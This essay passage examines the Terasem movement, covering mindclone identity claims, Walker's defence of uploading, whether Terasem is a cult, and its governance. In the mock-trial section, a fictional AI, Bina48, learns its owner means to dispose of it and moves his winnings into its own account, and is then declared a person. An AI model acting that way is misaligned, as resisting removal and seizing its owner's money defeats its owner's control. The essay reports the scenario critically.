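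Rothblatt admits that some people and their mindclones will stop synchronising and lead separate lives. She maintains that even these would be the same person, and compares them to someone who spends ten years in Ethiopia and then ten in China, whose friends would still recognise him. But the traveller lived through both decades himself. If a person spent ten years in Ethiopia while their mindclone spent the same ten in China, neither would remember the other's experiences.

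By 2014, Rothblatt was describing the same situation as a divorce. She told Rebecca Hiscott in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* that a mindclone could become an independent legal person once psychologists found that it had autonomy, empathy and a personality different from its original's. Hiscott reports that this might happen up to half the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that one identity will "always span" the two. Rothblatt could say that the law may treat one person as two for convenience. But her test for a divorce is a difference of personality, and she thinks personality is part of identity. If enough difference creates a new person, then one identity did not always span the two. If it doesn't, then the courts would be dividing property that belongs to a single person.

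Terasem's consent form describes the possible results as new, legally independent persons, while Rothblatt describes a mindclone as a continuation of the participant's identity. A participant who signs up hoping to live longer has good reason to ask which of these Terasem is offering.

### Whether Walker's defence of uploading helps

In an interview with Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider responded to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil by calling uploading "not a route to digital immortality but suicide". She asked what could guarantee that the upload was you and not a copy that existed while you were dead. Her charge of suicide applies to procedures that destroy the brain in order to scan it, which Terasem's questionnaires don't do. Her worry about copies does apply to Terasem, and some supporters of uploading partly share it. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, quoted in *Michael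 Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), thinks uploading is possible in principle and describes the result as "a new and equally valid version" of the person.

The most useful defence for Terasem is *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) by the philosopher Mark Walker, which starts from the difference between a type and a token. Every copy of *Hamlet* is a token of a single type, the play, which survived the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript. Walker argues that a person is also both a token, a particular physical individual, and a type, a pattern that many individuals could share. On this view, uploading preserves the person as a type even though the token is lost.

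Walker supports this with a case in which you will have a severe stroke tonight. Aliens offer to replace you with a replica that matches you to the molecule except that its arteries are healthy, and only one of you can survive. Most people Walker asked preferred that the replica survive, even though it meant losing their present body. In another case, we discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night during sleep. Walker doubts that anyone would conclude they had been born that morning and had no children.

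These cases suggest that people care about more than their bodies. Hauskeller would answer that caring about a pattern is different from surviving. He considers the same literary comparison and thinks it leaves out the reader. Two people absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* may briefly have the same thoughts without becoming one person.

Even if Walker is right, his view supports less than Rothblatt claims. He holds that when an original survives the copying, it has the better claim to be the person, because it shares both type and token with the earlier self. On his account, Ruth has a better claim to be Ruth than her mindclone does, and something real is lost when she dies. Rothblatt promises that someone whose body died but who had a mindclone "would not feel that you personally died", but Walker's account offers only the survival of a type, as *Hamlet* survives the loss of any one copy.

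Walker also assumes what Terasem most needs to prove. He lists three conditions for uploading to work: computers can be conscious, we can capture the necessary information about a person, and the person survives the process. He defends only the third and takes the first two for granted, including a scan that captures all the information in a brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) opens by describing two routes, gradual replacement and scanning, which also begin with the brain.

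Walker imagines choosing between a lost Shakespeare play in the author's own hand, with the last two pages missing, and a complete copy by an assistant. He would take the copy because it has the whole play. With a mindclone, however, the original is complete and the copy isn't. Even a diligent user records so little that mindware would have to fill in most of the person, as if it were writing most of the play's scenes itself, and the result might be an excellent play without being the one Shakespeare wrote.

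*We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) argues that all human brains are arranged in roughly the same way, so the specifics are what matter, and a machine that contains someone else's brain does a person no good. Mindware that fills gaps with what people typically think or remember would put other people's specifics into the mindclone.

Rothblatt argues that identity comes in degrees. She cites Aaron Lansky, who rescued over a million Yiddish books from dumpsters and had them digitised, and argues that Yiddish literature would be alive even if only 98% of it had survived. She is probably right, but Lansky's team scanned the books themselves. A mindclone would be more like a set of new books that a good mimic wrote from descriptions of the lost ones.

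## Whether Terasem is a religion or a cult

For members of the Terasem Faith, a mindclone is an answer to death as well as a scientific hypothesis. The Faith's four tenets are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological, and love is essential. Gabriel Rothblatt, Martine's son and then a Terasem pastor, explained them to a conference of Mormon transhumanists in his talk *Terasem Movement Transreligion* (2013). He said that the purpose of life is to create diversity, unity and "joyful immortality", and that people are gradually making God by building technology that is ever more knowing, powerful and benevolent. Love, he said, means that other people's happiness is essential to one's own.

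Terasem holds that death is optional because nobody dies as long as enough information about them survives. Instead, they remain in "cybernetic biostasis" until mindware can revive them. *Dini Transhümanizmin Bir Örneği Olarak Terasem Trans-Dini* (Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, 2022) explains that, on this view, a person really dies only by leaving no mindfile or biofile, or by asking not to come back. Filling in a mindfile is therefore a religious act, and Gabriel Rothblatt lists "uploading" among the Faith's core rituals, along with meditation and meeting other people.

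Martine Rothblatt wrote the Faith's central text, the *Truths of Terasem*. It answers six questions, with ten points under each question and six subpoints under each point, making 360 subpoints in all. Members gather at ten o'clock on the tenth of every month to play music, share art, recite and discuss thirty of the Truths, and do yoga, covering the whole text in a year. They can meet online or at one of two "ashrams", in Melbourne Beach, Florida, and Bristol, Vermont, and a member can also hold a gathering alone. The calendar also includes six daily times for tuning in to Terasem's internet radio station, four holidays a year, and a convocation every leap year.

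Terasem also broadcasts mindfiles into space from dishes at Melbourne Beach. The anthropologist Abou Farman heard Martine Rothblatt explain this in 2007 and quotes her in *Health beyond the carbon barrier* (2019). She said participants had "already achieved a certain level of immortality" because parts of their mindfiles were up to five or six light years away. The same reasoning would apply to anyone who has appeared on broadcast television, since those signals also travel into space.

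The idea of a religion devoted to leaving Earth came from Octavia Butler. In her *Parable* novels, Lauren Olamina founds Earthseed, which holds that God is change and that humanity's destiny is to settle other worlds. Giulio Prisco summarises the novels in *Octavia Butlers fictional religion of ‘Earthseed’ inspires real religious movement* (2014). Olamina's daughter calls Earthseed "an unusual cult". Near the end of her life, Olamina admits that she can't give her followers individual immortality, only a chance for the species. Prisco suspects that this is too impersonal to satisfy most people, and he likes Terasem because it adds the hope of resurrection by technology. Terasem offers this hope mainly through mindfiles.

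### How Terasem came to be called a cult

In April 2014, Jessica Roy profiled Terasem for TIME in "The Rapture of the Nerds". Lori Rhodes, who helped run Terasem Movement, Inc., told Roy that her sister had warned her not to get involved because the organisation looked like a cult. Rhodes got involved anyway. She said that any religion starts with just a few members, and that she supposed organised religion was "cultish" in general.

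This is weak support for the accusation because it is only the sister's impression, reported without her reasons by someone who disagreed with her. Women of Grace's *Rapture of the Nerds*, a post on an American Catholic blog, repeated the story under the heading of the latest New Age religion and added, of the nickname, "I couldn't have said it better myself." The post also claimed that 32,000 people were "buying this service", but that was the number of free accounts.

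In her MercatorNet article *Silicon Valley immortality*, Denyse O'Leary correctly described Terasem's accounts as free. Discussing Terasem's prospects, she remarked that a science fiction writer had started Scientology. But Octavia Butler, whose novels about a religion inspired Terasem, did not start one herself. The Rothblatts founded Terasem and have always acknowledged her influence.

Other religious writers were dismissive of Terasem without calling it a cult. Wesley J. Smith heard a Terasem organiser named Jason Xu speak at a conference in California. In First Things' *New-Time Religion*, he described the group as "a transhumanist church of sorts". He complained that it was vague. He did call the Raelians a cult, after hearing a speaker for them at the same event. Raelians believe that extraterrestrials designed life on Earth.

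Roy's article appeared while Gabriel Rothblatt was running for Congress as a Democrat in Florida, which made his religion more newsworthy. The Catholic blog mentioned his candidacy and his previous job managing a pizza restaurant. He lost. New Times' *Terasem*, an interview with him from the following year, quotes a Republican critic who had called his "radical ideas" too extreme for Florida families. The critic may have had Terasem in mind, but the quotation doesn't identify the ideas.

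Prisco complained that he had spent a video call explaining Terasem's science and philosophy to Roy and that she used none of it. He parodied the result as a warning that cultists who "worship computers" were taking over Congress. Yet he conceded that her article was "not bad or unfriendly" and a good first introduction. Prisco is hardly neutral, since he formally joined Terasem in 2011, according to his own page, Turing Church's *Terasem*. He objects to what Roy emphasised but doesn't dispute any fact she reported.

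### A religion, and its claim to fit with other religions

Terasem accepts that it is a religion, so calling it one is hardly an accusation. Martine Rothblatt told TIME that she and Bina wanted people to be able to "believe in God consistent with science and technology". Gabriel Rothblatt is less comfortable with the label. He told New Times that calling Terasem a church "makes it taboo", but the Transreligion is registered as a church with the US tax authorities.

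Scholars have reached a similar view of transhumanism in general. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that transhumanist groups fit a reasonable definition of religion even when they call themselves philosophical or scientific. One of his examples is the Order of Cosmic Engineers, whose founding members included Bainbridge. Martine Rothblatt hosted its second meeting in 2008, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*.

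Geraci borrows the term "authentic fake" for such movements, meaning that fraudulent practices can still serve real religious functions, such as building a community and giving people a sense of purpose. Terasem's gatherings clearly serve those functions. "Fraudulent" is harder to justify, because fraud requires deceit and the founders seem to believe what they teach. Martine Rothblatt, for example, has said that she and Bina signed up long ago with Alcor, an organization that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

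Her claim that Terasem is compatible with every other religion is more doubtful. "We are the forest, and all religions are trees in the forest", she told the Church of Perpetual Life, a congregation in Florida that promotes life extension. Smith asks where a technological God leaves the God of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt, writing in a Turkish journal of Islamic studies, make the same objection more precisely, arguing that Terasem replaces the God who Jews, Christians and Muslims believe created the world with one whom people create.

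Terasem could answer that it asks nobody to resign from anything. A Catholic can keep a diary on LifeNaut, recite poetry on the tenth of the month and still go to Mass, but she can't consistently say the Creed while affirming that God is still under construction. The forest image also favors Terasem, since to accept it she must regard her church as one tree among many and Terasem as the whole forest.

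Terasem fits better with some religions than with others. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, said at Smith's conference that in Mormon belief "even God did not start as God". When Gabriel Rothblatt addressed the Association, he was delighted to have found that Wilford Woodruff, an early president of the Mormon church, kept a journal for 63 years and urged others to keep one. Rothblatt considered this practice the essence of uploading. Smith suspects that Mormon authorities would not endorse Cannon's transhumanism.

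### Whether religious hopes distort the science

*Reflections on the Truths of Terasem 3.4.4* (Novoa, 2020) quotes Martine Rothblatt as saying that most of the Truths summarise confirmed science and that others follow logically from it. She calls the rest "self-fulfilling prophecies", things that members want to be true and can make true by their actions. This description is candid, but readers have to work out which Truths belong in which group.

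The Faith teaches that people with good enough records never really die, while the Foundation's consent form presents a closely related claim as a hypothesis to test. Nobody has revived anyone from a mindfile, so the belief isn't confirmed science. Nor is it a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the belief that people will settle Mars could be if enough people worked at it. Enough work may also produce software that talks exactly like a dead person, but if such software can't be conscious, or can't be that person, more work won't change that.

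Novoa's essay contains a clearer case of doctrine interfering with data. Truth 3.4.4 excludes "vicious people" from resurrection in software. Novoa writes that he believes this "without a doubt" but worries about how anyone would decide who is vicious. Terasem's future God would have to judge from the mindfile, and bad people could lie in theirs. Novoa admits he has no solution.

The problem is wider than he suggests, because it also affects people who aren't vicious. Bainbridge's questionnaires are useful only if people answer them honestly. Somebody who thinks her answers will determine whether she lives again has a strong reason to make herself look kinder than she is.

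In the same essay, Novoa expected good people to leave out painful memories to spare themselves and others future suffering. He compared a person's values to a Christmas tree and the memories to decorations that can be chosen. In 2025 he warned against such omissions, which is better science, and the change shows that at least one committed believer could revise his view.

The Faith also has a stake in the technology. Yeşilyurt and Yeşilyurt quote a Terasem website as saying that the movement began because ignorance was holding back nanotechnology, which needed a social movement and a transreligion to nourish and guide it. An organisation with that purpose is badly placed to judge whether the technology will work. The *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* has also moved from Terasem's educational branch, Terasem Movement, Inc., which published the 2020 issue, to the religious branch, which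 publishes it today.

None of this makes Terasem's hypotheses false. Many scientists have hoped for a particular result and been right. They usually guard against letting that hope bias their conclusions by using a test that could produce a result they don't want. Terasem's panel test is a weak safeguard because it is not blind and has no pass mark.

Writing about popular books on artificial intelligence rather than Terasem, Geraci recommends that authors who mix religious and technical promises do so openly, so that the public can debate both. Terasem does well by this standard. The promise of salvation is obvious in a Terasem text that offers joyful immortality, whereas Ray Kurzweil's readers may not notice it in his work.

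### BINA48 in court

Terasem has also promoted its ideas through mock trials. Martine Rothblatt organised the first in 2003 at an International Bar Association meeting in San Francisco. Farman attended the third, which Terasem held in Florida on 10 December 2007. The date is International Human Rights Day and, in the Faith's calendar, a holiday celebrating transcendence.

The case involved a fictional BINA48 because Terasem had not yet released the robot. Charlie Fairfax, a veteran who has lost an arm, buys an AI named Bina48 to help him operate an artificial limb. With its help, he wins $10 million in an online game. He plans to get rid of it, but Bina48 finds out and moves the money into its own PayPal account, so he sues. A real judge presided and asked whether Bina48 was competent to stand trial or this was like "suing a toaster oven". The witnesses included Bainbridge, the AI pioneer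 Marvin Minsky and several bioethicists. The judge declared Bina48 a legal person with autonomy and awareness, and the audience cheered.

The ruling had no legal force and is not evidence that a mindclone would be conscious. In the scenario, the AI could discover a plot against itself and outwit its owner, but the real robot never came close to that. A mock trial is a reasonable way to ask what the law should do if such an AI ever exists, and Farman describes the series as part of an attempt to draft ethical guidelines for future kinds of person. He also noticed that nobody in the room was concerned about the injured veteran's well-being.

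Farman places Terasem alongside cryonics, whose supporters regard frozen bodies as patients. He argues that people in both movements take on duties of care towards future persons because of what is in storage now. His account explains better than the word "cult" why an audience would cheer for a fictional computer program.

### Terasem's conduct

People often use "cult" only to express disapproval of a small religion they find strange. The serious accusation is that a group coerces its members, isolates them from family and friends, exploits them financially, or has leaders whom nobody may question.

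The accounts of journalists, scholars and religious critics contain no sign of coercion. Anybody can use LifeNaut without joining the Faith, and Gabriel Rothblatt says that people can also work for Terasem's goals without joining. To join formally, people take a pledge, attend gatherings, begin a mindfile and send in a video accepting the basic principles. The video requirement is something of a creed, though a mild one by the standards of most churches. Xu had given Smith the impression that there was no creed.

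Terasem could be in a position to coerce members because its organisations store their most private memories and its doctrine treats those files as the route to another life. A member who fell out with the leadership might fear for their privacy and their chance of that life. I know of no report that Terasem has used a mindfile against anyone, but none of these accounts comes from a former member, who would know best what leaving was like.

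There is also little sign that Terasem isolates its members. Members may keep their own religions, and the main obligation is a monthly meeting that many attend by video. Rhodes ignored her sister's warning, but nothing in her story suggests that she stopped speaking to her.

Suspicions about money go back to 2008, when First Things guessed that Terasem would profit from selling "longevity products" to its subscribers. There is little to support this. Joining is free, donations are voluntary, and the known charge is $99 for storing cells. Gabriel Rothblatt, rejecting the idea that Martine started a church to save on tax, told New Times that she pays 99.5% of the costs. A tax deduction returns only part of a donation, so she would not gain unless the money came back to her in some other way, which her critics don't allege. But Gabriel is her son, and by then he worked for her company, United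 Therapeutics. His figure is also difficult to check, because American churches are exempt from the annual public returns that most other charities must file.

Authority is the least settled of the four. Gabriel Rothblatt contrasts Terasem with religions whose texts came down from heaven. He says "it's no secret that Martine is a human being", and members can revise what she wrote. Novoa cites editions of the Truths from 2012 and 2016. Gabriel also says that most religions offer an answer, "whereas Terasem is about the conversation". That is hard to reconcile with a description of the Truths, quoted on Prisco's page, as a book that "provides the answers".

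Terasem tolerates disagreement about its central promise. Prisco, who helps to run its colloquia, says that his own version of the Faith does not emphasise mindclones or cryonics. In December 2025 he hosted a talk by the philosopher David Pearce, who argued that digital computers can't combine tiny bits of experience into a single conscious mind. Pearce thinks that even a whole brain emulation would be a kind of zombie. The *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* then published a summary of his talk. A movement that punished doubt would not do this, although it is easier to tolerate dissent from a guest speaker than from a member who wants to change the rules.

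The leap-year convocation exists to settle important policies, so members have at least a formal opportunity to change them. But when Novoa raised his doubts about who would deserve resurrection, he hoped members would debate the matter and "come together under the guidance of the Founders". The founders also pay nearly all the bills. None of these accounts makes clear whether members could outvote the founders, and none describes an attempt.
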